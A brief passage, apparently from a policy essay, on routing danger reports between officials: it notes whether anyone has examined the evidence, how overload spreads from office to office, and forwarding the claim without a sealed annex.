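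In practice, one recipient's response can affect the next. An official who hears that the developer took no interest in a report may assume there was nothing in it, so the message should indicate whether anyone has examined the evidence. An overloaded office would also pass its unread warnings to the next office, overloading it too unless it had spare staff. Each transfer adds people who know about the danger, so only the claim should move automatically, without the sealed annex.
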